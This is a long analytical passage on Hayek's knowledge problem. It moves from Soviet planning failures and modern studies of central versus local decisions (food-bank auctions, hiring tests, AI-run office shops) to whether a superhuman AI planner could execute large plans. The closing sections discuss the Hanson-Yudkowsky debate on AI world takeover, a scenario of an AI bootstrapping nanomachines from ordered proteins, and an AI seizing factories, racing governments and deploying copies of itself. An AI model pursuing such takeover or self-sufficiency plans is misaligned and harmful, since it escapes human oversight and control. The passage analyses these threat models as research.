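An attempt in 1972 and 1973 to use input-output tables shows why faster calculation helped so little. These tables list how much of each industry's product every other industry needs. Gosplan asked the ministries for the figures, and their institutes divided the inputs each ministry was requesting by the output it wanted to plan for. The resulting ratios therefore reflected the ministry's opening bid in negotiations over the plan, although they looked like technical data. If Gosplan then changed the output target, the institutes had to start again.

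Suppose the steel ministry asks for 0.6 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel when its furnaces need 0.5. A computer would solve the worked balance exactly and at once, but from the wrong figure, so it would order 117 tonnes of coal instead of 105.3. The error would spread to every other balance that involved coal, and more rounds would not remove it.

Kushnirsky gives two more reasons why planners disliked input-output tables. The tables start with what consumers and other final users want and work back to what industry must make. Soviet planners found it easier to start with what industry could make and then decide whose requests to satisfy. They also wanted to check figures for sources against figures for uses that came from different people. An input-output model couldn't provide that check because it calculated both from the same assumptions.

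### What the system did well

Any correct account of central planning has to allow for what the Soviet Union achieved under it. In the second half of 1941, as the German army advanced, the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 large factories east. In 1942, it made about 24,000 tanks, while Germany, with access to the industry of much of Europe, made fewer than 10,000. The Soviet Union also launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in 1961.

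These projects had goals that leaders could state simply and check. They could see whether a rocket reached orbit, and the army found out quickly whether a tank worked. Military inspectors sat in the arms factories and could refuse poor goods, a power that few civilian customers had. Design offices for aircraft and rockets also competed with one another, so the state did not rely on one person's judgement about what to build.

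Above all, these projects had priority. If a plan allocated more steel than the country had, the tank factory got its share and a furniture factory went short. This method is crude, but it protects the top priorities without anyone having to correct the rest of the plan. It can't protect everything, because a sector has priority only if others give way to it. Soviet civilians went without to an extent that people elsewhere might have refused to accept, and many went hungry during the war.

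Even favoured industries did not trust the supply system. Defence producers tended to make their own materials and components as well as the finished product, which was expensive but reduced their dependence on the plan. Priority could not make up for every mistake. The giant Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972, after years of quarrels among its designers.

The wartime record is also weaker evidence for planning than it may seem. Emergency orders did more than balanced plans to keep the factories running in 1941 and 1942, and the Allies sent food, lorries and raw materials. Wartime Britain and the United States also directed much of their industry centrally. The comparison shows that governments can redirect an economy quickly when they care about a few products far more than about anything else. A planner with a single goal would have this advantage, at least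 while it could make others bear the hardship.

### Growth and productivity

The Soviet economy grew quickly for decades. Apart from the 1940s, total output rose by 5 to 6 per cent a year between 1928 and 1970, according to Western estimates. Growth then slowed to 3.7 per cent a year in the early 1970s, 2.6 per cent in the late 1970s and 2 per cent in the early 1980s.

In 1987, the Soviet economists Vasily Selyunin and Grigory Khanin argued that Soviet national income had risen six- or sevenfold since 1928, while the official figure was about ninetyfold. Much of the difference came from hidden price increases on supposedly new products. Historians therefore face a milder version of the planners' difficulty, because they too must work from figures that factories had reasons to inflate.

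The most favourable account by a leading economic historian is Robert Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003), which compares the Soviet Union with other countries that were poor in 1928 and ranks it among the most successful. High output targets and soft budgets led factories to hire people who would have added little to output on the farms. The same targets and budgets made managers careless with steel, but they helped industry grow while there was spare labour. Allen thinks growth slowed once this labour ran out and the leaders invested heavily in old factories and remote Siberian resources.

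An economy can grow by using more labour and machinery or by using them better. The Soviet record is worse on the second kind of growth, which economists call productivity growth. Abram Bergson compared the Soviet Union and other socialist countries with Western ones in 1975. After allowing for differences in capital and land, he estimated that output per worker was roughly a quarter to a third lower in the socialist countries.

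*The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), by William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, found that, after accounting for investment and education, the Soviet Union had the worst growth in the world from 1960 to 1989. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the system worked well until a few bad decisions in the 1970s, although Allen's case rests largely on the years before 1960.

Easterly and Fischer also disagree with Allen about the slowdown. They explain it mainly by the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. A workshop with ten lathes and ten operators gains little from an eleventh lathe, and the Soviet Union kept adding machines long after it had stopped finding workers to run them. On this account, productivity did not suddenly get worse. Allen puts more weight on waste, such as refitting old plants when replacing them would have been better.

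Neither account settles why Soviet productivity was low. Bergson's gap reflects poor calculations, missing facts, false reports and careless work, and perhaps also later industrialisation than in most of the West. Kantorovich's shadow prices would have charged factories properly for capital, and a planner who used them might have stopped buying lathes for empty workshops. Part of the slowdown may therefore have come from not using known mathematics.

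### What would have prevented the failures

Wasteful transport is the strongest case for using computers in planning. *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency* notes that Russian observers repeatedly complained about trains carrying cement past each other in opposite directions. Suppose a northern cement works supplies a southern town while a southern works supplies a northern town. Swapping the customers avoids both long journeys, and linear programming can find such swaps among hundreds of works and towns. It needs only capacities, orders and distances, which are fairly easy to check.

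More computing would also have helped with goods that planners left out of their balances, since a computer could have tracked far more than 2,000 goods. But each new balance needed norms, and Markevich and Gregory found that planners in the 1930s set norms largely by "feel" and "intuition". Forty years later, Gosplan and the ministries still based them mainly on what factories had used in the past, with a reduction for expected improvements. Planners would therefore have needed better information first, and a factory that expected a stricter norm had reason to keep its use high.

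To fix the shortage of thin tubes, the planners could have set a separate target for each type, which takes computing power and knowledge of what customers need. The tube works would still have preferred easy orders, so somebody would have had to check that it filled the others. If customers had been free to refuse thick tubes and buy elsewhere, the planners might not have needed the separate targets or the checks.

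Constant changes to the plan are harder to blame on any of the three problems. A fast computer could have recalculated every supplier's orders whenever a superior raised one factory's target, and this would have prevented some shortages. But it could not have given a mine time to dig coal that the steelworks needed the next morning, or stopped several levels of officials from issuing conflicting orders. The officials had that power because the leadership wanted to be free to intervene.

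The First Five-Year Plan failed for a similar reason. The planners could see from simple arithmetic that the targets were too high, but the leaders punished people for pointing this out. Honest reports would have helped only if the leaders had been willing to hear them, so the incentive problem lay with the leaders and not, as is usual, with the subordinates who report to them.

Slow innovation fits Hayek's explanation better, though not perfectly. Said writes that the Soviet Union stayed focused on steel, coal and cement while Western countries moved into plastics and microelectronics. A planner can't order a product that nobody has thought of. But Soviet leaders knew about plastics from abroad, and in 1958 they launched a large programme to expand the chemical industry. They had trouble getting factories to change. A director who stopped the line to introduce a new material risked that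 month's bonus and could expect a higher target if the change succeeded.

Kushnirsky thought that people blamed planners too much for all this. Most of the planners Kushnirsky had worked with were well qualified, but when the economy's basic incentives failed, right and wrong decisions had much the same effect. Kushnirsky may have been inclined to defend former colleagues, but the disappointing results of the ASPR support the argument. New computers changed little when ministries supplied the same figures for the same reasons as before. The results don't show what computers could have done with good data, because Gosplan never had any.

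The surviving documents on many failures are compatible with all three explanations. In the late 1930s, the minister of heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their plans for years while receiving only 40 to 50 per cent of the supplies they had requested. The head of his supply department admitted that it could not really check the factories' orders. The department gave one administration 100 units and another 90, and planned to do the reverse the next quarter to see what happened.

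The factories may have lied about their needs, and the supply head did speak of "greedy opportunists". But some may not have known how little they could manage with until they had to try. The department may also have had the figures to judge some requests but too few people to check them all. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need to know how much each factory actually needed, and nobody measured that at the time.

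## Modern tests of central against local decisions

Some modern organisations have moved a decision from headquarters to local staff, or the reverse, and kept good records of the results. Economists can use these records to estimate what local knowledge was worth. This is hard to do for Soviet factories because nobody knows what they really needed.

### Food banks that bid for donations

Feeding America is a charity that collects truckloads of surplus food from manufacturers and shops and distributes them to about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005, it assigned loads using a queue, in which a food bank's place depended on how much food it had already received compared with the number of poor people in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a load, and it lost its place either way.

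Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, reports that the queue allocated food almost exactly in proportion to need, as its designers wanted. An area with 1 per cent more need got 1.01 per cent more food. But food banks got about three-quarters of their food from local donors, and Feeding America knew little about what these donors gave. For example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when Idaho already had a warehouse full of them.

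Prendergast, an economist, was on the committee that replaced the queue with auctions. Food banks now bid for loads with an invented currency called shares, and the highest sealed bid wins. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares in proportion to need, so a food bank in a poor area can outbid one that is better at raising money. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn up to 2,000 shares for taking a load nobody wants. The auctions still ran twice a day in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

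The bids showed that food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, because local donors already gave them plenty of produce. Food banks with good local supplies gave up about 760,000 pounds of cheap food a year for another 112,000 pounds of popular food. Those with poor supplies gave up 59,000 pounds of popular food for 390,000 pounds of cheap food. These figures assume that every food bank spent all its shares, but the better-supplied ones left many unspent, which lowered prices for the others.

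The differences between food banks were much larger over two months than over five years. Prendergast concludes that much of the gain came from meeting temporary needs, such as those of a food bank whose fridges happened to be full. Hayek had stressed facts of this kind, which change quickly and matter only in one place.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimated that moving food to where it was more useful raised its value by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing loads closer to home.

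### What the auctions added

In *Choice by Design*, the economist Sam Altmann used the records of 26,617 auctions held between 2014 and 2017 to work out what each food bank needed at different times. Altmann then simulated how the same food banks would have fared under other systems. The table gives the value of the food under each system in tons a day. The other systems are measured against the auctions, whose value is set at the 320 tons a day that Feeding America had to give away.

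| System | Value of the food (tons a day) |
|---|---|
| Queue, with each load offered to about ten food banks | 215 |
| Queue, with each load offered to every food bank if necessary | 232 |
| Auctions of one load at a time | 270 |
| Auctions of many loads at once | 320 |

The total gain is 105 tons. About 16 per cent of it comes from offering loads to every food bank, 36 per cent from letting food banks bid to show how much they want a load, and 48 per cent from letting them see many loads before they choose. The last two figures are uncertain, as the gain from bidding could plausibly be from 4 to 66 tons and the gain from seeing many loads from 16 to 83 tons.

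Seeing many loads helps because a food bank in a queue does not know what it will be offered next. If it needs pasta and the charity offers rice, it may take the rice and then have no room for pasta later. Altmann estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a load under the queue. In another simulation, the centre assigned every load at random, and the food banks did worse than if Feeding America had given them nothing, because they had to fetch and store food they could not use well.

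This is good evidence that a central office can waste resources because it lacks local facts. But the office used a simple rule that treated a pound of potatoes like a pound of cereal. Prendergast found that Feeding America could have designed a somewhat better central system with the information it had, although that system would still have done much worse than the auctions. A planner could also wait until noon and allocate all the day's loads together, so the largest part of Altmann's gain does not depend on a market.

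The missing facts may not have been hard to record either. Altmann attributes about 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in food banks' stocks. Altmann inferred these stocks from the bids, so the figure may include other temporary needs. Still, warehouse computers could report most stocks to headquarters every hour, and a planner might use those reports to match much of what the auctions achieved.

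Such a planner would have to account for false reports, because a food bank could get more food by hiding what it had. The auctions deal with this by making food banks bid shares for food. A food bank that bids high for cereal it does not need has fewer shares left for the food it needs.

Feeding America also kept control of the most important decision, how much each area deserved. John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, but he became one of the system's keenest users. Prendergast does not regard the result as a victory for markets as such, since the charity sets the budgets and the food banks choose what to spend them on.

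### Government buyers in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on local control with 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought routine supplies for government offices. Some officials got more freedom to buy without a superior's approval, some got bonuses for good performance, some got both, and the rest carried on as before.

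Officials with more freedom paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality, while bonuses had little effect on average. Freedom helped most where the superior tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, and bonuses worked better where the superior approved purchases promptly.

The experiment gave officials freedom at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of organisations that chose their own structure. But the 9 per cent saving is weaker evidence for the value of local knowledge than it might appear, because much of it seems to have come from getting round superiors who caused delays. The officials probably did know which shops were cheap, but a central office that approved good purchases within minutes might have produced a similar saving.

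### Factories in the 2008 recession

In a crisis, headquarters may be better at hard decisions such as closing a plant, while local managers may see sooner what customers still want. The American chemical company DuPont debated this in the slump of 1920–21. One executive wanted to appoint a "dictator", but the company eventually gave its department heads more power.

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) used the recession that began in 2008 to test the two views. In 2006, interviewers had telephoned plant managers in ten rich countries and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing, and the managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers.

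Aghion and colleagues found that, in industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2 per cent a year in firms that gave plant managers more power and by 11.8 per cent in more centralised firms. In other industries there was almost no difference. Census data on American factories showed a similar gap of 3.5 percentage points. They found that the gap opened in 2008 and closed after about five years.

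Their explanation uses a simple model. Headquarters gains from keeping control if

P × (1 − α) × k > C.

Here 1 − α is the chance that the plant manager's favourite option is not the most profitable one, and k is what the firm loses if the manager takes it anyway. P is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results that this has happened, and C is the cost of watching those results.

Suppose in normal times P is 0.5, 1 − α is 0.4, k is 100 and C is 10. Control saves 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 and costs 10, so headquarters should keep it. A recession raises k to 150 because there are more painful decisions for managers to avoid. But it also makes results so erratic that headquarters can rarely tell a bad decision from bad luck, and P falls to 0.1. Control now saves 0.1 × 0.4 × 150 = 6 and still costs 10, so headquarters should give it up.

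The data fit this account, because local control helped most in industries where factories added and dropped many products or where share prices were unusually volatile. The result also held among factories belonging to the same firm. But firms chose how much control to give their plant managers, so those that gave more may have differed from the rest in ways the study could not measure. The lack of a gap in calmer industries suggests that local control is not always better, and Aghion and colleagues do not claim that it is.

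The study compares plant managers with human headquarters with the reports and computers of 2008. In the model, a planner that was better at telling bad decisions from bad luck would have a higher P. It would also need to learn what customers wanted as quickly as the plant manager did.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Local managers sometimes have information that headquarters lacks and still make worse decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group. The firms encouraged them to use the result but let them make the final choice.

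The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the economists could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covered 131 locations, found that people hired with the test stayed in the job about 15 per cent longer.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar applicants to choose from and found that those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. The managers had met the applicants and could have noticed something useful that the test missed. If that was why they overruled it, their hires should have stayed at least as long as those of other managers. The likely explanation is that the managers' bias and mistakes did more harm than their private information did good.

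The firms did not choose at random which managers would make exceptions, so a manager who made many may have had other problems too. The jobs also suited a hiring test because they were similar in many places, thousands of people had done them, and employers could easily see how long each person stayed. A firm hiring someone to lead its first project in a new country would have much less data on which to base a test.

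### Who decides what a shop should stock

Retail chains have moved many decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s, the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to give out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder, Debbi Fields: "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

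Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987 it linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and by 1991 a system automatically reordered goods for each shop. Managers at headquarters decided what every shop would stock. Meanwhile, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007.

These cases show that central control of thousands of local decisions can work commercially. They do not show how much of the success came from central control, because nobody ran similar shops without it. Some of the success may have come from the lower prices that large chains can demand from suppliers. Customers also still chose what to buy, so headquarters learned something about local tastes from every sale. Walmart lost money on goods that nobody wanted, unlike the planners who kept ordering tinned seaweed.

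In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) examined orders for more than 19,000 combinations of product and shop in a supermarket chain. Managers regularly overruled the automated ordering system by moving orders from busy days to quiet ones. They seemed to be right, because the system did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves.

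The researchers then wrote a method that learned from the managers' changes. In their calculations, it spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The managers knew something useful that the system's designers had left out, but a computer could learn enough from their orders to copy and improve on what they did, without anyone having to ask them to explain it.

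In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car parts retailer. Letting merchants overrule the software reduced profitability by nearly 6 per cent overall. Their changes helped with products whose sales were still growing but did harm with older products. A likely reason is that the software had years of sales figures for an old brake pad but very few for a new one, so the merchants could add more to decisions about new products.

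### Copying the habits of the best workers

The supermarket system learned from orders, which are simple numbers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied whether AI could pass on a skill that is harder to describe. They followed 5,172 people who gave technical support by text chat. An AI system trained on past chats suggested replies as they worked, and the company introduced it to teams at different times.

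With the AI, workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, and began to write more like the most skilled. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. When the system went down, people who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its advice and not just copied it.

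This is some of the best evidence that AI can spread tacit knowledge, such as how to calm an angry customer. But the knowledge was not very local. Customers everywhere had trouble with the same software, so a reply that worked in one office usually worked in another. The chats also recorded nearly everything the workers could see, whereas a record of somebody repairing a pump would leave out much of what that person saw.

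The company still depends on its best workers when a new fault appears, because past chats contain no good answer to it. If those workers start accepting the system's suggestions without much thought, the system will have fewer good examples to learn from.

Running a small business depends much more on local facts. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser they could consult by text message. On average it made no difference to performance, but owners who were already doing well did better with it and those who were struggling did worse. One possible reason is that the adviser had plenty of general business knowledge but only the owner's account of local conditions, so the owner had to judge which suggestions would work. An adviser with access to the shop's accounts and a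 camera at the door would have depended less on the owner's judgement.

### Shops run by AI

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products and set the prices, and people stocked the shelves. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the shop lost money.

Claude made three mistakes even though it had the fact it needed or could have looked it up. One involved local knowledge that a customer had given it. Claude charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero and did not change its plans after the customer told it that a staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked the price.

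Anthropic later used newer models, gave them better records of stock and customers, and made them check costs before quoting a price. By December 2025, the shop had few loss-making weeks. Better models and procedures produced this improvement with the same kind of customers and office, so ignorance of local conditions was probably not the main problem.

False information was harder to handle. When the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give goods away, partly by showing it forged company documents. Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, reports that it lost hundreds of dollars. The models in these trials are now well behind the best, so the trials are a poor guide to how often an AI would make such mistakes today. But even a much better model would need some way to check a document against a source the customer did not control.

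### A simulated planner against a simulated market

None of these studies compares a planner with a market across a whole economy, but a computer simulation can. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) simulates economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. Its score, called the loss, combines eleven problems, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and corruption, so lower is better.

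The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with better protection against shocks. It won in all fifteen economies of the main test and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero tried afterwards. A program that searched for disruptions that would make the planner lose found none.

Fernández Salguero gives several reasons not to treat this as evidence that planning works better. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random and never lets it move. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, the expected number of sectors without a firm is

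150 × (149/150)^140 ≈ 59.

In a representative economy, 61 sectors, or 40.7 per cent, had no firm. In a real market, somebody would see that nobody was selling bread and open a bakery. In the simulated market nobody can, so the price of bread rises while small amounts arrive from informal suppliers and emergency reserves. The planner sets an output for every sector without having to build anything first.

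The simulation also assumes away most of the knowledge problem. The planner knows how much of each good every sector needs to make its product, how much each sector can produce, and what quality people require. Its estimates of demand are wrong by only about 3 per cent on average. The firms do not use the table of inputs and never have to buy inputs.

The scoring also helps the planner in other ways. Suppose a country makes 110 tonnes of steel, uses 10 in its coal mines and has 100 left for builders. The simulation would compare the planner's full 110 tonnes with what the builders want, as if the mines had used none. It also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance, and they stay at zero whatever disruptions occur.

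In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner failed to meet 8 per cent of demand for essential goods, while the two markets failed to meet 78 and 67 per cent. But only the planner had a rule that put essential goods first. Real governments often ration fuel or release reserves in an emergency without planning the rest of the economy.

In a separate test, people did worse by exaggerating their needs, because the program penalised reports far from an auditor's estimate and the auditor already had a fairly good idea of the truth. Gosplan had no such auditor, and a better test would have to include the cost of finding one. Fernández Salguero proposes that future versions make planners and firms use the same technology, let new firms enter, and give each fact only to the people who would know it in real life.

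## Whether a superhuman planner could carry out a large plan

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it could take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Much of their disagreement was about how much one mind could achieve without everyone else's knowledge, which bears directly on whether Hayek's argument applies to a superhuman planner.

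### How much one mind would need from others

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had invented the computer mouse and built early versions of hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. Engelbart planned to use these tools to build better ones, and to keep repeating the process. Hanson thought that if any small group could advance faster than the rest of the world by improving its own methods, this one should have had a chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. His explanation was that an effective tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

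Hanson had made a broader version of this argument nine years earlier. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) argues that people who imagine the future tend to picture groups that supply all their own needs, such as space colonies or a laboratory that suddenly overtakes everyone else. An isolated group may become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve, and they stay far ahead because they can draw on specialists all over the world.

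Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed mind would need much less from other people because it could learn more than a human from the same evidence. A few programmers to teach it, and later the data available online, would be enough. He also thought AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. If two AIs with different designs each saw an apple, they would form their own internal concepts of it, and neither could simply load the other's. Each AI's improvements would therefore tend to stay with that AI, which could then pull ahead of the others.

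Yudkowsky answered the point about trade by arguing that an AI could take over its suppliers' work. Engelbart's team had to buy chips and electricity, so it could not make either better or cheaper. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that orders custom proteins online, receives them within 72 hours and uses them to start making machines that build things atom by atom. These machines could produce their own spare parts and solar cells. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had designed such machines, assumed that any faulty part would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects, but Yudkowsky thought this too optimistic. Finding out why a new machine doesn't work takes trials, so even the self-sufficient AI he imagined would have to learn some things slowly.

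AI has since developed in ways that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence, yet large language models get most of their knowledge in roughly this way. Yudkowsky thought a small group of teachers would be enough to start with, but these models needed a large share of everything people have written. One system can now hold much of the world's written knowledge, so Hayek's argument has to rest on knowledge that nobody has written down or facts that change from week to week.

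### Applying Hayek to superintelligence

Adam Thierer uses Hayek's argument against governments that want to control AI in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, but other writers have used it against the AI itself. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* that an AI trying to run everything would lack an enormous amount of data. For example, there may be no record that people on one street keep telling each other they would like a coffee shop. To learn such things, they write, the AI would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", a spy in every café and perhaps a probe in every brain. They also note that people have often resisted rulers who tried to watch them and plan their lives.

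Two of the essay's footnotes limit its argument. According to one, an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, since many governments rule territories that they badly mismanage. The other restricts the claim about computational difficulty to finding the best solution. With these concessions, the essay gives good reasons to expect a centralised world to be a poor one, but little reason, apart from people's resistance, to expect an attempt at centralisation to fail.

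Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more directly that the attempt would fail. Reed considers an AI that does its own research inside a data centre and keeps improving at it, with little contact with the outside world. Reed argues that, contrary to what many people expect, this AI would not soon become superhuman at everything else, because it could not practise. For most kinds of work, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps they took. Training on this material is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. A more efficient learner would not help much, because many tasks have no relevant data to learn from.

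The AI could try to practise in simulations, but it would need a way to tell whether it was improving. Reed cites a finding that, on a common test of programming ability, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. An AI that improved itself against such tests could wrongly believe it had become a brilliant politician or general. Reed compares its likely experience to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed enjoys planning for weeks before each game, but the plans are usually useless within five minutes.

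This is a good argument against an AI that stays in a data centre until it acts, but a much weaker one against an AI that has already worked in thousands of offices, laboratories and factories. Reed accepts that wide use would supply the missing data. Reed also accepts that an AI company could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras, though this would be slow and expensive. So the argument is mainly about how soon an AI could acquire these abilities, and whether it could do so unnoticed.

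Reed also doubts that an isolated AI could learn quickly once it got out, because it would have lacked the varied real problems needed to develop a good way of learning. This seems too strong, since an AI could practise adapting to thousands of unfamiliar games, programs and simulated machines, and some of that skill would probably carry over to real problems. The board game also suggests a different lesson from the one Reed draws, because somebody still wins even though every player's plan goes wrong, and the winner is often the player who adapts best.

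### How one goal differs from a whole economy

Suppose an AI has to build 20 power stations in three years, for its owner's purposes or its own. Unlike Gosplan, which had to decide how many towels, tractors and textbooks a country should have, it only has to decide what helps to build power stations. It needs to know about the ground, roads and workers at each site, but almost nothing about what millions of other people want to buy. It can also give its project priority over everything else it controls, as the Soviet Union did with tanks.

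A superhuman planner could buy its cement instead of making it. Buying from entrepreneurs leaves them in place, which avoids Martinelli's objection that no AI could replace the market because abolishing it would remove the entrepreneurs who drive it. When the planner orders a pump, it benefits from what the foundry workers know about casting metal without having to learn any of it. If a quarry closes and gravel becomes more expensive, suppliers look for substitutes on the planner's behalf. Everyone depends on a worldwide division of labour, as Hanson points out, but this is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because an AI with money can use it like any other customer.

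A planner can buy what it needs as long as people are willing to sell and the market still exists. Cosmos Institute warns that a planner may destroy the system it needs to understand, because people change what they want and how they behave when someone starts directing them. An AI that buys 1 per cent of the world's cement hardly raises this problem, but one that seizes the cement plants does, because the old prices no longer reflect what cement is worth and the old managers may no longer cooperate.

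At that point, the AI faces the same problem as Mises's railway builder, because it has no market prices for comparing steel with labour. But it is better placed than the socialist state Mises had in mind, because it has one goal and can therefore give steel a shadow price, measured in days saved on the power stations. If it has also filled its own factories with sensors, it may know most of the production figures it needs to calculate that price.

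Getting to that position is hard, because a nearly self-sufficient project still depends on other people. Yudkowsky pointed out that a factory might make 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. The chip's maker can stop the project, and may know things about making chips that the AI doesn't.

The planner can also settle for a plan that is good enough. Many of the results on the difficulty of planning are about finding the best possible plan, and businesses often manage with much worse ones. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky mentioned a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, with the less efficient ones taking ten years to go out of business. An AI with plenty of money could waste a third of its steel and still finish its power stations. It has less room for waste if it is racing a rival or trying to overpower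 a government, because the plan has to work before the other side responds.

### Copies on the spot

Hayek thought planners would have to leave many decisions to the person on the spot. An AI planner can fill that role with copies of itself. A construction company with 20 sites needs 20 good managers it can trust, and they may be hard to find. An AI can run a copy of itself at each site for the cost of the computing. Each copy can watch through cameras, talk to the drivers and order more gravel without asking anyone.

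A copy also knows what the centre is trying to do. A human site manager may not report a crack in a wall if he doesn't know that the centre plans to put a 200-tonne generator next to it. A copy that knows the whole design is more likely to see why the crack matters. But an agent on the spot can still ignore a useful fact that somebody tells it, as happened in the early AI-run shops.

Copies of an agent may find it harder than it sounds to share what they learn. Yudkowsky wrote that even two minds running the same code would need a special language to exchange new knowledge directly, because each would have stored it in its own way. They could still write to each other in ordinary words. The centre could also copy the most experienced agent to another site, which no company can do with its best foreman. This would help with general skills, such as spotting a bad weld, but less with local knowledge,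 such as what the agent had learned about the road to the first site.

A copy of an AI running on a computer in the site office sees only what the cameras and the people there show it. It needs a robot or a willing worker to tap a pipe or dig a test hole. The benefit of having copies everywhere therefore depends partly on the machines and people around each copy.

### How quickly orders go out of date

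A simple model shows how much faster reports would help. Suppose the centre directs work at a large number of sites, and on any day there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions at a site change enough to make the current orders wrong. A bridge closes, for example, or a supplier goes bankrupt. If the centre relies on a report that is d days old, the chance that nothing has changed since is

0.98^d.

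Orders based on a 30-day-old report are out of date at about 45 per cent of sites, compared with 2 per cent for a one-day-old report.

Suppose 20 per cent of the sites also depend on something nobody records, such as an access road that floods every April. The centre's orders fail at these sites, however recent its reports are. At the other 80 per cent, the orders work if nothing has changed since the last report.

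| Age of the reports | Orders out of date | Orders that work if everything is on record | Orders that work if a fifth of sites depend on an unrecorded fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 45% | 55% | 44% |
| 7 days | 13% | 87% | 69% |
| 1 day | 2% | 98% | 78% |
| No delay | 0% | 100% | 80% |

Replacing monthly reports with daily ones raises the share of orders that work from 44 to 78 per cent. Removing the remaining day's delay adds less than two percentage points, and better communication alone cannot raise the share above 80 per cent. To do better, the planner has to discover the unrecorded facts. If it puts a copy of itself at every site, and the copies notice three quarters of these facts in time, the share rises to 95 per cent.

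Whether 78 per cent is good enough depends on the plan. Suppose there are 20 sites, and the orders succeed or fail at each one independently. If the plan needs all 20 to succeed at the first attempt, it has less than a 1 per cent chance. Even with copies at every site, the chance is only about 36 per cent. But if the planner starts work at 20 sites and needs only 12 of them, daily reports alone give it a 98 per cent chance. A planner with spare sites can therefore succeed even if there is a good deal it doesn't know. Gosplan's taut plans had few spares, so a single missing part could stop a whole factory.

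Spare sites help much less if the same unrecorded fact affects many of them. For example, all 20 might use cement from a works that has changed its recipe without reporting it. The centre might notice such a problem sooner than anyone on the spot, because it sees the same cracks appear at several sites.

The 2 per cent and the fifth are invented figures, and real projects vary widely. In the model, a wrong order also can't be corrected. Usually, a lorry driver who meets a flooded road turns round and reports it, and the planner sends the next lorry another way. The site loses a day. The most important factors are therefore how often the planner can be wrong without the plan failing, and how long it takes to discover each mistake.

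### What a planner would still have to find out

A planner needs fewer local facts if it makes its workplaces more alike. In a comment during the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compared a future factory to the inside of a computer chip, where nobody walks around and the parts behave so regularly that they need no supervision. An AI could build its power stations from identical modules made indoors. It would then need to know much less about each site, though it would still need to know about the ground, the road and the neighbours.

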